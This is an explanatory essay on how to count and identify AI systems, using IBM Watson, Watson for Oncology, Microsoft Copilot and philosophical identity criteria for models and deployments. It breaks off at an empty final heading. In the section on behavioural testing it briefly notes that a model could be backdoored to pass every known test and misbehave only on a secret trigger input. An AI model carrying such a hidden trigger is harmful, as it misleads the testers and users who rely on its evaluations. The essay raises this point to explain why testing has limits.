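# One general-purpose AI system or many task-specific ones: what counts as a single system in deployment

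## IBM Watson and what an AI product name refers to

Companies often sell several artificial intelligence (AI) products under one name, as IBM did with Watson. In 2011 the name referred to a computer that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Within a few years IBM was also using it for software that recommended cancer treatments, tools for law, tax and customer service, and interfaces that let outside developers build Watson features into their own programs. These products shared some software but differed in the data they drew on, who had trained them and what they could do.

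Anyone who buys, tests or regulates such products has to decide whether they are one AI system or several. A hospital that reads about a good result for "Watson" needs to know whether the result applies to the software it plans to install. If that software has a fault, other hospitals need to know whether theirs has it too. Engineers also have to decide whether it is better to build one general system for many tasks or a family of specialised ones, which is a separate question that people easily confuse with the first.

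### The layers under a product name

David Ferrucci led IBM's quiz project, whose machine won on January 14, 2011. In his account (Ferrucci, 2013), "our Watson computer" means one machine with one job. In 2015 Eric Brown, IBM's research director for Watson, described Watson in IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* as a "collection of cognitive-computing technologies" that IBM combined differently for each of its solutions. The name therefore covered both a particular installation and a set of technologies, and discussing them clearly takes at least five terms.

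| Term | Meaning | Example from Watson |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained component, a set of learned parameters (numbers that training adjusts), that turns inputs into outputs | The statistical model that weighed the evidence for each possible quiz answer |
| AI system | A model together with what makes it usable, such as instructions, data sources, tools, filters and an interface | The whole quiz machine, including its library of texts and its search engines |
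| Configuration | The exact combination of model version, instructions, data, tools and settings in use at a given time | One release of the quiz machine, with a particular version of every component |
| Deployment | One AI system in use by a particular organisation, for a particular task, with particular users | Watson for Oncology at one hospital in Florida |
| Product name | The commercial label under which a vendor sells one or more AI systems | "Watson" |

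In *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013) count over 500,000 lines of code in the final quiz machine, across more than 130 component projects. The team recorded each release as a file that listed the components and their versions. The file did not capture the whole configuration, because the engineer in charge of a release also had to set component parameters, update the data and retrain the machine-learning models.

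A deployment usually involves two organisations. The provider develops or commissions the model or system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer uses the system in its own work. For Watson for Oncology, IBM was the provider and the hospitals were the deployers.

Three techniques make it harder to see how many models and systems a product name covers. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on narrower data, which changes its parameters. Retrieval fetches documents or records when a request comes in and adds them to the model's input without changing its parameters. A router is software that selects which of several models answers a request. A vendor can therefore make two products from one set of parameters by attaching a different document collection to each, or put several models behind a single chat window, and the customer may not notice in either case.

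A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and developers can build it into many systems. A task-specific system is one that a provider builds, tests and offers for one defined task. It may well be built on a general-purpose model, so a single product can contain both.

### How the quiz machine answered a question

A *Jeopardy!* contestant hears a clue, presses a buzzer and loses money for a wrong answer. A machine playing the game therefore needed an answer and a reliable estimate of its chance of being right, usually within about three seconds. In *Building Watson* (2010), Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues describe how their design, which they named DeepQA, produced both. Their figures date from the year before Watson's televised match.

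The team first assembled a library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, thesauri, news articles and literary works. Software then added related passages from the web. During play, Watson had no web access, so it could look up only what was in the library.

Watson first analysed the clue. Several programs parsed its grammar, and others looked for the word that gives the type of the answer. In a clue about a chess move with two pieces of the same colour, that word is "maneuver" and the answer is castling. The team found 2,500 distinct type words in a sample of 20,000 clues, and the 200 most frequent covered less than half of the sample. Hand-made databases for the popular topics would have left most clues without an answer, so the team preferred general tools for reading ordinary text. Question analysis also split compound clues into parts that Watson could answer separately.

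The machine then ran many searches over its library for each clue and extracted several hundred titles, names and phrases from the results as candidate answers. The team cared more here about catching the right answer than about excluding wrong ones, since no later step could restore an answer that the searches had missed. For about 85 percent of questions, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. A scoring step that took little computation cut the list to roughly 100 before the more computationally demanding work began.

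Evidence scoring required heavy computation. For each remaining candidate answer, the machine searched again with the candidate added to the clue's terms, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the results. One clue read "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and one retrieved passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A scorer that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon almost equally on this passage, but one that compares logical structure favors Nixon because it identifies him as the person pardoned. Other scorers checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes, and the date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

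In the last step, the machine merged and ranked the candidate answers. It joined candidates that were the same answer in different words, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", then applied statistical models to rank them. The team had trained these models on old questions with known answers to determine how much weight to give each score, and the weights for puzzles differed from those for plain factual clues. One example asks which country shares Chile's longest land border. Simple search scores favour Bolivia, because a border dispute had kept the two countries in the news. The evidence from geography and from the text passages favours Argentina, the correct answer, which came out ahead in the final ranking. Each answer had a confidence score, which a separate strategy program used to decide whether to buzz.

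Watson took about two hours to answer a question on a single processor. According to the slides *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010), which have the same title as the paper, this fell to two to six seconds once IBM had spread the work over 2,880 processor cores. The team kept a separate installation for development, which was easier to change and ran 2,500 questions on about 1,500 cores in a few hours. So even before the match, there were two installations of Watson.

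It is hard to identify a single model in Watson. Its parsers, early filter and final ranking all had learned parts, alongside a lot of hand-written code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence*, the team trained a system to learn which modules work best for a given question and its evidence, rather than training one system to answer questions directly. An experiment by Brown and colleagues supports this. The full system answered 71.1 percent of 3,508 unseen clues correctly, and 50.0 percent with all the evidence scorers removed. Removing any single scorer never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point. Engineers could replace almost any one part with little difference in the results, although enough replacements would have produced a different system.

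### What IBM had to change for a new field

In 2008, the team tried an early version of the machine on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared tests for search and question-answering software. DeepQA was then answering more than 50 percent of quiz clues correctly but, without adaptation, only about 35 percent of TREC questions. The team spent some weeks adding a few components that earlier researchers had tuned to TREC, and retrained the ranking model on TREC questions. Accuracy on TREC rose above 60 percent. When the team repeated the exercise in 2010 with a better base system, adaptation raised accuracy from 51 to 67 percent.

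This is good evidence that the architecture could transfer to another task, but weaker evidence that it could transfer to medicine or tax law, because most TREC questions, like quiz clues, can be answered with a short fact stated in some document. Transfer between such tests could also go badly. IBM's previous question-answering program had been among the better entrants at TREC, but after four weeks of adaptation it got 13 percent of quiz clues right.

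IBM's procedure for harder moves to a new field, *AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012), starts from a working baseline system and repeats a cycle until the system is accurate enough for the application. As part of this cycle, engineers retrain every component that learns from data, especially the final merger, which weighs the results of all the others. They therefore need many questions from the new field with known answers. Experts in the field then check the system's output, because it may give correct answers that the answer key left out.

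Other work replaces or extends the library. Researchers look for books, articles and reports to fill gaps in coverage. They also look for structure that the software can exploit, such as separate sections in a medical text for a disease's description, diagnosis and treatment. Engineers then rebuild the indexes.

The remaining work is developing new algorithms. Researchers sort the system's errors into classes and estimate the "headroom" of each, meaning how much overall accuracy would rise if they solved the whole class. Where the headroom is large enough, they devise a new algorithm and keep it only if it measurably improves the system. Ferrucci and Brown call this research the most expensive part of adaptation. In 2012 they predicted that it would shrink as the stock of algorithms grew. The software framework, the stock of algorithms and the way of working therefore carried over from one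 field to the next, but researchers had to retrain the weights at the centre of the quiz machine.

IBM's sales plan had sounded simpler. In October 2011, Manoj Saxena, who ran the Watson business, described one commercial platform built around the quiz machine, plus "industry perspective cartridges" (SiliconANGLE, 2011). Each cartridge would hold tools and content for loading documents, training, version management and testing. That covers much of the retraining and the new library, but not the invention of new algorithms, and "cartridge" is a poor description of a research programme of uncertain length.

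Adapting Watson to medicine took a lot of invention. According to Ferrucci's slides, the team first ran the unmodified quiz system on 188 diagnosis questions from a doctors' competition, which were still quiz-like. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) addresses a harder kind of question, in which a paragraph about a patient is followed by a question such as which part of the nervous system is affected. No single document contains the answer. Finding it requires inferring Parkinson's disease from the patient's tremor and stiff face, then recalling where in the brain the disease does its damage.

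Lally and colleagues built a larger system around Watson. One component extracts symptoms, test results and other facts from the case description. On unseen cases, 71 percent of what it extracted was correct, and it found 65 percent of what it should have found. Another component turns those facts into short questions and sends them to Watson. The system then turns the answers into nodes and links in a graph and uses a probabilistic calculation over the graph to assign a confidence to each possible conclusion. On medical test-preparation questions, the combined system did better than Watson alone. Both the larger system and the component descended from the quiz machine have "Watson" in their names.

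### Watson for Oncology

IBM developed Watson for Oncology, the best-known Watson medical product, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. InformationWeek's *IBM Watson Finally Graduates Medical School* describes the early plan to combine the hospital's database, which held more than 20 years of patient records, with Watson's ability to process language. Mark Kris, a lung cancer specialist there, would help write training cases. IBM's own paper *Watson* (2013) described a clinical system similar to the quiz machine, which would explore a broad range of hypotheses, show the evidence for each and point out missing information.

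Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation by the health-news outlet STAT, reports that the treatment recommendations in the product hospitals bought came entirely from training by a couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors. The doctors decided what patient information the software needed and what it should recommend. The software searched the medical literature only for articles to show beside a recommendation that the training had already fixed, whereas in the quiz machine the texts had determined which answer came first.

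STAT's reporters watched one of the training sessions, on bladder cancer. The software marks its top recommendation in green, alternatives in orange and treatments it advises against in red. For patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, the doctors had to choose colours with little evidence to go on. The training used the doctors' preferences rather than outcomes, such as how long patients lived after each treatment. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, openly defended this as bias based on vast experience, which is a reasonable position where no trial exists. Because the advice was separate from the literature, the two could also fail to match. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, sometimes got a recommendation for a taxane drug for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, along with a study of patients whose cancer had.

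Most of the public research on the product measured "concordance", or how often its recommendation matched what local oncologists would do. In an unpublished Danish study the rate was about 33 percent, and the hospital decided not to buy it. Elsewhere the rate was as high as 96 percent for some cancers.

Neither figure shows whether patients did better. If the software agrees with the doctors 96 percent of the time, patients mostly get the treatment they would have had without it. When agreement is only 33 percent, the software may be wrong, the doctors may be wrong, or both treatments may be acceptable, and finding out which would require comparing outcomes. The rate also depends heavily on where the study is done. The Danish oncologists thought the product put too much weight on American studies, while a Taiwanese hospital that follows the same guidelines as American doctors expected its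 advice to be useful. The studies therefore largely measured how much local practice differed from Sloan Kettering's. IBM had at that point published no study of the effect on doctors or patients, and every concordance study except one involved a paying customer, IBM staff as authors, or both.

Even the name "Watson for Oncology" covered more than one version of the system. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand added local treatments, and its oncologists followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. They saw little use in having a machine repeat their own rules. A hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists used the modified system and followed its suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time. The benefit there may have been large, since the alternative was a generalist with little cancer training, but the high rate of compliance does not establish that. At the very least, the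 product's value differed between the two hospitals for reasons that had little to do with the software.

### One name for several things

By 2016 IBM offered more than three dozen Watson programming interfaces. David Kenny, Watson's general manager, said in an interview for *IBM Watson* (Leaf, 2016) that "right now there isn't a single Watson", and listed Watsons for oncology, radiology, endocrinology, law, tax code and customer service. He argued that having separate systems let IBM train each one with the right data and expert partner, and that they performed better because they were focused. Yet he still referred to Watson as a single system in the same interview when he spoke of the need to "leave Watson running at all times, just like the human brain".

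Users also spoke of Watson as a single system. The head of thoracic oncology at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told STAT that patients were getting "a worldwide consultation", although the recommendations came from one hospital in New York.

The ambiguity mattered most when a project went wrong. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had worked with IBM on its own oncology adviser, similar to the one at Sloan Kettering. The hospital spent more than three years and $60 million on the project before shelving it. IBM told STAT that this work was separate from the effort to create Watson for Oncology. That is quite plausible as a description of the systems, because a different hospital was training a different adviser. But both projects had carried the Watson name, and the press had presented the Houston one as the main early example of Watson in health care.

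Deborah DiSanzo, who headed IBM's health division, rejected the idea that Sloan Kettering's role biased the advice, saying, "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have." Scientific American objected that Watson for Oncology's recommendations did not come from that data. IBM later said that DiSanzo had been referring to Watson in general. If so, her remark gave no assurance to a hospital considering the cancer product, which was the subject of the investigation. IBM had also distinguished this product from the rest of Watson in the Houston case, but there it did so to keep a failure from being attributed to the product. Both replies may have been sincere, but a reader who knew only the Watson name could not tell which systems either one covered.

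IBM kept the Watson name as the technology under it changed. In 2022 it sold much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. In 2023 it launched watsonx, a platform on which companies train, adapt and run large language models, including some from other developers. The original quiz machine did not use large language models, which are the kind of model behind today's chatbots.

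Microsoft's "Copilot" is a more recent case. The National Advertising Division, part of the American advertising industry's system of self-regulation, reviewed Microsoft's claims for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. BBB National Programs reported the findings in *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025). Microsoft used the name in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook, Teams and a feature called Business Chat. Business Chat could not generate documents in the other applications, so users had to take manual steps to get the results that Copilot produced directly inside Word or PowerPoint. The reviewers concluded that, because Microsoft called all of it "Copilot", consumers would not necessarily understand the difference. They recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose Business Chat's limits, but found adequate support for its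 claims about summarising and drafting text. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but said it would follow the recommendations.

The reviewers inferred the confusion from the wording and context of the advertisements, so we can't learn from the decision how many customers the advertisements actually misled. The decision is useful for showing that the Copilots differed in what each application allowed the assistant to do. Two Copilots could differ in this way even if they ran on exactly the same model.

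### Competing definitions of "model" and "system"

Speaking only of models and systems, instead of product names, helps only to a degree, because people do not agree on those words either. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and found the boundary between the two unclear.

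The word "model" adds to the confusion because it has two senses. In the older sense, a model represents something outside itself, as a weather model represents the atmosphere. In the newer sense, a model is the part of a system that does the reasoning. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose wording has shaped many laws and technical standards, has moved towards the newer sense. In 2022 it defined AI models as "actionable representations" of a system's surroundings, and in 2024 it called a model a "core component" that makes inferences. Sun and colleagues favour the newer sense and give a good argument for it. Fine-tuning a chatbot to be helpful and polite makes it represent its original training text less accurately, but people don't consider it any less of a model.

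Writers also disagree about whether a model can be a system by itself. Some researchers say it can, but the EU's AI Act requires further components, such as a user interface. Sun and colleagues agree with the Act, arguing that a model in isolation neither receives anything from an environment nor affects one.

Their own working definitions are narrow. An AI model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, which specifies exactly how those parameters turn inputs into outputs. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside and the configuration that connects the parts. An element belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. The standing instructions that a provider writes for a chatbot and a document database for retrieval are not trained parameters, so they belong to the system rather than the model. A fine-tuning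 adapter belongs to the model because it is a small set of extra trained parameters that developers attach to an existing model.

On this view, a vendor who gives two customers different document collections is running one model in two systems. If the vendor also fine-tunes the model separately for each customer, the models differ too. Many large models contain an internal router that sends each piece of text to some of several "expert" subnetworks. Sun and colleagues count the router and experts together as one model, because the experts work together on one inference and cannot operate separately. By the same reasoning, when a router picks among models that could each answer alone, the system contains several models.

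Some cases are still hard to classify. A safety filter may be a list of forbidden words or a trained network. If it is a trained network, it has its own parameters but is not obviously part of the main model. The definitions also apply only to systems that use neural networks. Watson fits them loosely because it had many trained parts, hand-written code around them and a library that was clearly not a model.

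Vendors do not keep to the narrow usage of "model". OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3, a document that describes a model and its limits, and changed the title to "System Card" from GPT-4 onward. Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering. Sun and colleagues accept that companies may bundle and label as they like, provided that an identifiable organisation is responsible for each obligation. That seems right, but readers then have to check what "model" covers in each document.

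### One example, four counts

Suppose a vendor has one general-purpose model and sells three products that use it: an assistant for contract lawyers, a customer-service agent and a tool that drafts medical notes. Each of the vendor's forty customers uses one product, with the customer's own documents and instructions. Halfway through the year, the vendor rewrote the instructions and filters without changing the model's parameters, so each customer has run two versions.

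This example contains one AI system if we count models, three if we count products, forty if we count deployments and eighty if we count configurations. None of these counts is wrong. An engineer tracing a flaw in the trained parameters has one model to examine. A buyer comparing what the vendor offers has three products to compare. An investigator looking into why a clinic received a wrong note in March needs to find that clinic's deployment and the configuration it was running at the time. If the update had also changed the parameters, there would have been two models.

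How to count systems depends on what the count is for. Whether one general system works better for many tasks than a family of specialised ones is a separate question. Kenny answered both in a single reply in 2016. "There isn't a single Watson" is a count, and anyone with access to IBM's software could have checked it by looking at what the products shared. Kenny's claim that the separate Watsons performed better because each was more focused is about engineering, and someone could check it only by giving a general system and a specialised one the same work and comparing their accuracy and cost.

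## Criteria for calling two AI systems the same

Checking Kenny's count of the Watsons requires a rule for when two of them are the same system. People use at least four such rules. The simplest compares behaviour, and treats two systems as the same if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Engineers may instead compare internal structure (the architecture and parameters) or check whether the same training process produced both. A buyer may care more about whether two systems do the same job and meet the same standards for doing it properly.

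Each rule can apply to systems that exist at the same time, such as copies of one product in two hospitals, or to a system before and after an update. Philosophers call sameness at one time synchronic identity and sameness over time diachronic identity.

### Same behaviour

Glukhov (2026) argues in *Position* that neither behaviour nor structure nor training gives a learned model an identity of its own. On his view, people who call two models the same are applying a convention, usually an unstated one.

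Glukhov's case against behaviour as a criterion rests on the limits of testing. Tests can prove that two models differ, but they can't prove that two models are the same, because models that agree on a million inputs may still differ on one that nobody has tried. Neural networks are flexible enough to match each other at any finite set of points and diverge elsewhere. Glukhov contrasts this with ordinary software, where a specification fixes what the program should do and a tester can, at least in principle, check all of it. The contrast is less sharp than he makes it, since most large programs also have far too many possible inputs for anyone to test. He is more convincing on security, where an attacker could alter a model so that it passes every known test and misbehaves only on one particular input.

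Testing can put an upper limit on how often two models disagree. If they disagree on a share *p* of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in *n* randomly drawn inputs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.1 percent and *n* = 3,000, that chance is just under 5 percent. A tester who finds no disagreement in 3,000 random inputs can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the disagreement rate is below about 0.1 percent. In general, when a test finds no disagreement, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about 3 divided by the number of inputs.

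For many purposes, it is enough to test a random sample of inputs and estimate an upper limit on how often two systems disagree. A company replacing one invoice-reading model with another mostly needs to know how often the results will change, and can decide whether up to 1,000 changes in a million invoices would be acceptable. But the limit holds only for inputs like those sampled. A test on German invoices doesn't show how often the models would disagree on Japanese ones, and a random sample would almost certainly miss an attacker's secret trigger phrase. Testers of chatbots also need a rule for what counts as agreement, because chatbots usually generate words partly at random and may phrase the same answer differently on two runs.

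### Same internal structure or training

Architecture is fairly easy to compare, since developers write it down. Parameters are harder, because many different settings compute the same function. For example, if an engineer swaps two units in a hidden layer of four, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same four contributions in a different order, and the output does not change. Four units can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so at least 24 parameter settings give the same function. Two such layers give at least 24 × 24 = 576. For a layer of 1,000 units, the number of orderings has 2,568 digits.

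Some changes to a model's numbers that leave its results the same are continuous. Many models represent words as lists of numbers, which can be pictured as arrows in space. Some of their calculations depend only on the arrows' lengths and the angles between them, so all the arrows can be rotated together by any angle without changing the results of those calculations. Infinitely many such rotations are possible.

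A rule that requires identical parameters would therefore treat models as different even when they behave alike on every possible input. Glukhov suggests a convention that picks one representative from each set of equivalent parameter settings. Engineers could, for instance, sort hidden units by the size of one weight before comparing two networks. This removes differences caused by known symmetries, but it doesn't help when two networks compute slightly different functions, as separately trained ones usually do.

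Identical parameters are much more useful as a sufficient condition than as a necessary one. Two copies of one parameter file, running on the same software with the same settings, compute the same function for practical purposes, so nobody needs to test millions of inputs to establish that they match. Much of commercial AI consists of such copies. The vendor in the earlier example could compare files to show that all forty customers use the same model. Glukhov's argument is stronger when a developer retrains a model or trains a replacement from scratch. Matching files also show only that the model is the same, not the system around it.

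Developers keep records of their data, code and evaluations, so they could call two models the same if both came from the same documented procedure. Glukhov argues that this doesn't settle the question, because someone still has to decide when two training runs count as the same. Training usually starts from random parameters, so repeating a procedure gives a different network unless the developer also fixes the random choices. Training records are good for finding out which models learned from a faulty dataset, but they are weaker evidence that two models will answer alike.

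Glukhov wants people who compare models to state which differences they are ignoring. For example, a developer may store a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory. The compressed model counts as the same as the original if small changes in output don't matter, but not if the parameters have to match. Glukhov expects a hierarchy of such rules, each stricter than the last, which seems to describe engineering practice better than a single line between "same" and "different".

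### Same function and standards

None of these rules depends on what a system is for. Philosophers have long debated whether purpose can settle the identity of manufactured things, and David Wiggins thought it could not. He pointed out that clocks are made of many materials and work by very different mechanisms, so the word "clock" groups objects by their use and reveals little about how they work. He held that natural kinds such as cats have a "principle of activity", a lawlike way of coming into existence, continuing and ceasing to exist, and that clocks as a group have nothing comparable.

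Carrara and Vermaas (2008), in *The fine-grained metaphysics of artifactual and biological functional kinds*, describe a way round this objection. Function alone may be too coarse, but it can be combined with other features into what they call "function+". They discuss features taken from engineering. An operational principle is how the parts work together to achieve the purpose, as a wing's shape generates lift when the wing meets the air at an angle. A normal configuration is the arrangement that engineers generally agree embodies the principle best, such as a car with four wheels and a liquid-cooled engine at the front. Two aeroplanes with different numbers of seats differ physically but can share an operational principle and a normal configuration.

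Carrara and Vermaas don't insist on these additions, and much of their paper is about the opposite consequence, that physically identical objects can belong to different kinds once function is part of what a thing is. A chemical plant may use one length of pipe to carry fluid and an identical length to hold the structure together. Manufacturers made aspirin in the early twentieth century to relieve pain, and now make the same tablet to prevent blood clots as well. Whether two such objects differ in function depends on whether function comes from the designer's intentions, the user's intentions, the object's role in a larger system or the reasons people keep producing it. The same difficulty arises if one customer uses a chatbot to screen job applicants and another uses an identical copy to practise for interviews. The two systems have different functions if the users' intentions determine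 function, but may have the same function if the designer's do.

Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, adapts the account to AI. He argues that most AI systems have no agreed normal configuration, since engineers can build a good spam filter, for example, in many ways, and that standards for working properly vary with place and use. He therefore replaces the engineering notions with trustworthiness, meaning a system's capacity to keep specific commitments.

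Ferrario's account has three parts. The techno-function is what designers built the system to do, in the form "predict X using Y", such as predicting credit risk from financial data. Systems with the same techno-function belong to the same kind. The trustworthiness profile is the system's set of commitments, which might include keeping accuracy above 90 percent or keeping the false positive rate for every demographic group at or below 7.5 percent. The trustworthiness level is a number for how well the system meets its commitments at a given moment. In Ferrario's toy example, where accuracy is the only commitment, the level is 1 when accuracy is at least 90 percent, 0.5 when it is between 70 and 90 percent, and 0 below that.

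With *P* for the profile and *τ* for the level, the two criteria are:

- **Sameness at a time:** *x* and *y* are the same system of kind *K* at time *t* if and only if both belong to *K* at *t*, *P*(*x*, *t*) = *P*(*y*, *t*) and *τ*(*x*, *t*) = *τ*(*y*, *t*).
- **Sameness over time:** *x* at time *t*₁ is the same system of kind *K* as *x* at time *t*₂ if and only if it belongs to *K* at both times, *P*(*x*, *t*₁) = *P*(*x*, *t*₂) and *τ*(*x*, *t*₁) = *τ*(*x*, *t*₂).

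None of these conditions involves a system's parameters. Ferrario imagines two parcel-sorting machines in a warehouse that run different neural networks. They may differ in accuracy, reliability and safety considered separately, but if their overall levels are equal, they are identical as sorting robots. He adds that the managers, who pay different maintenance costs for each, find this hard to accept. Their objection is reasonable, because the warehouse plainly contains two machines. The criterion makes better sense as a test of whether two things are of the same type, as two copies of a novel are the same book, than as a way of counting objects.

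The criterion for sameness over time has a gap. In another of Ferrario's examples, a fitness app develops a fault and its level falls. Engineers replace the model, and the level returns to where it was. Ferrario concludes that the original app did not persist and that the company has some justification for selling the repaired one as new. But the formula compares only two dates, so it counts the app before the fault and the app after the repair as the same. His conclusion depends on a further condition from his discussion of the formula, that the app must function properly without interruption between the two dates. The criterion should include that condition.

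### The hospital and the airports

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, applies the criteria to two illustrative cases. In one, a company supplies a hospital's emergency department with software that sorts incoming patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease then hits older people hardest, and the patients no longer resemble those in the training data. For about a month, the company retrains the model overnight on new hospital data. It also adds fairness constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and explanations of which changes to a patient's details would have changed the result. The hospital's engineers make further changes without the company's oversight. Clinicians notice that the explanations for different patients have become too similar to be useful in talking to families. The company maintains that the system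 is the same because its accuracy has held steady, but many clinicians believe it needs a full reassessment.

Ferrario's criteria mostly favour the clinicians. The fairness constraints and explanations alter the profile, and the retraining probably reflects a fall in the level. The system has therefore not persisted, unless the original commitments provided for these changes and the level function is robust enough to tolerate the fall. Stable accuracy is not enough to support the company's position, because accuracy is only one of the commitments. But the criteria leave a loophole, because a new feature changes the profile only if someone makes it a commitment. A company that adds explanations but promises nothing about them keeps the same profile on paper.

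The company in this case has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions. If the others did not receive the changes, this hospital's system would also be different from theirs under the criterion for sameness at a time.

The other case is a public tender for face-recognition systems at two airports. One vendor offers systems A and B. Both use the same open-source models to find and classify faces, and both passed the same tests of accuracy, robustness, safety and reliability. They differ in the interface and some workflow connections, and A is faster. The vendor charges much more for A and justifies the price with an index of "system operational adequacy" that includes speed. The authorities reply that the extra speed is worth nothing when passengers are queuing anyway. They conclude that A and B are the same product and that they should not pay a premium for A.

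Under Ferrario's criteria, A and B are the same if speed is among the commitments for both systems and their levels are equal. On the vendor's index the levels are unequal, so the systems are different. They would be the same if the level function treated every speed fast enough for a passport queue as equally good, or if speed were left out of the profile. The dispute is then about which commitments and weights to choose. The vendor has an interest in an index that counts the systems as different, and the buyer in one that counts them as the same. This is some progress, because it gives the two sides something specific to argue about, but it leaves open who should write the index.

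For auditors, Ferrario arranges the criteria as three checks in a fixed order:

1. The auditor compares the intended purpose of the two systems, meaning the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions.
2. If the purposes match, the auditor compares the profiles. These should list the measures, test data, thresholds and the rule for combining results into a level, with reasons for the weights.
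3. If the profiles match, the auditor compares the levels at the time in question, using monitoring records.

If the auditor finds a mismatch at any point, they stop the comparison and record that evidence about one system does not apply to the other. If everything matches, they record which tests, documents and corrections apply to both systems, and when someone should check again.

Suppose the vendor with one model and forty customers sells its contract assistant and its medical-notes tool under one name. None of the comparisons below depends on that name. Judged by structure and training, the two products contain the same model, but they behave differently because each has its own instructions and documents. Ferrario's procedure stops at the intended purpose because the products have different purposes, as Watson's cancer and tax products do. If two clinics both use the notes tool, their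 systems have the same purpose, and they also have the same profile if the vendor has promised both clinics the same standards. Their levels may still differ, for example because one clinic's doctors use local abbreviations that the tool often gets wrong.

### Systems without a single function

This account's first check is hard to apply to a general-purpose system. Ferrario asks whether the intended purpose of ChatGPT is to answer questions, automate work, comfort people, or all of these. He distinguishes the system's techno-function, generating text from prompts, from what users do with it and from the social roles it takes on in conversation, such as "virtual therapist". He recommends that providers document all three, along with the uses they do not permit.

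Better documentation would help an auditor, but it does not give the system a single function. If the function is "generating text from prompts", every chatbot is the same kind of system and only the profile can distinguish them. A narrower function, such as "drafting discharge notes for a cardiology ward", makes the comparison informative but covers only a small part of what the system can do. Ferrario's account allows either description, since he lets a techno-function be as detailed as the theory or the practical need requires. Whether two systems are of the same kind can therefore depend on how their function is described. His sorting machines are the same kind of system if their function is to sort parcels, but different kinds if the function also specifies the type of neural network.

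The account is most workable when read as applying to deployments. A hospital that uses a general-purpose chatbot only for discharge notes can state a purpose, commitments and a level for that use, and another hospital can compare its own profile with this one. The underlying model has no such profile. This reading fits Ferrario's account, which treats trained models as parts of AI systems rather than as systems. But it also means that the account cannot be used to determine whether two general-purpose models are the same.

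### Exact equality and tolerance

Ferrario's criteria require equal levels, but measured performance is almost never exactly equal. Two hospitals that test identical copies of a diagnostic tool on different samples of patients will get slightly different accuracies by chance. If the level is simply the measured accuracy, hardly any two systems will count as the same, and a single system will count as a different one almost every time someone retests it.

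Counting two systems as the same when their accuracies are within a set tolerance can break transitivity, the rule that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Suppose the tolerance is 2 percentage points, and A, B and C have accuracies of 90, 91.5 and 93 percent. A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, since each gap is 1.5 points. But A and C are 3 points apart, so A is not the same as C.

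Sorting systems into separate groups requires sameness to be transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Otherwise, A, B and C cannot be counted, because B belongs with both A and C, but A and C do not belong together. The problem is more serious with updates. If each update may lower accuracy by up to 2 points without creating a new system, ten updates can reduce accuracy from 95 percent to 75 percent while every version counts as the same as the one before. The statistical limit on disagreement has the same weakness, because if A and B disagree on at most 0.1 percent of inputs, and so do B and C, then A and C may disagree on up to 0.2 percent.

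Ferrario rejects tolerances on the distance between levels for this reason. He instead uses level functions with plateaus, like the toy example in which every accuracy of 90 percent or more gives level 1. A, B and C all have level 1, so they are the same and transitivity holds. But the plateau has an abrupt edge, so systems with accuracies of 90 and 99 percent are the same, while systems at 89.9 and 90 percent are different. Near the edge, the result of a test depends heavily on chance. If a system's true accuracy is exactly 90 percent, a test on 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 1 point, and the result will fall below 90 percent nearly half the time.

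Identity criteria also fail to be transitive outside AI. Carrara and Gaio, in *On the Logical Adequacy of Identity Criteria*, find this failure in many proposed criteria, and extend the formal methods for repairing them to account for the context and level of detail of a comparison. Carrara and Soavi (2014), in *Artifact Kinds, Identity Criteria, and Logical Adequacy*, argue that a lack of transitivity is not enough to show that artefacts have no real identity, because people can refine a faulty criterion step by step. This is a fair defence of artefacts in general, but the people running a deployed system still need to know when two systems count as the same.

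A practical alternative is to compare every version with one fixed reference, such as the version that passed the original tests. With A as the reference and a tolerance of 2 points, B passes and C does not. A system that moves far from A through many small updates therefore no longer counts as the same system. The result depends on which version is the reference, since all three pass if it is B.

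Combining several commitments into one level can also hide differences in where systems fail. Ferrario welcomes the combination because a small dip in one respect should not trigger an alarm when the rest is going well. But two triage systems can have the same overall level when one makes most of its errors on children and the other on elderly patients. A children's hospital would be badly mistaken to treat evidence about one as evidence about the other. The profile could prevent this by setting a separate minimum for each patient group, and for medical uses it probably should.

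### Copies that drift apart

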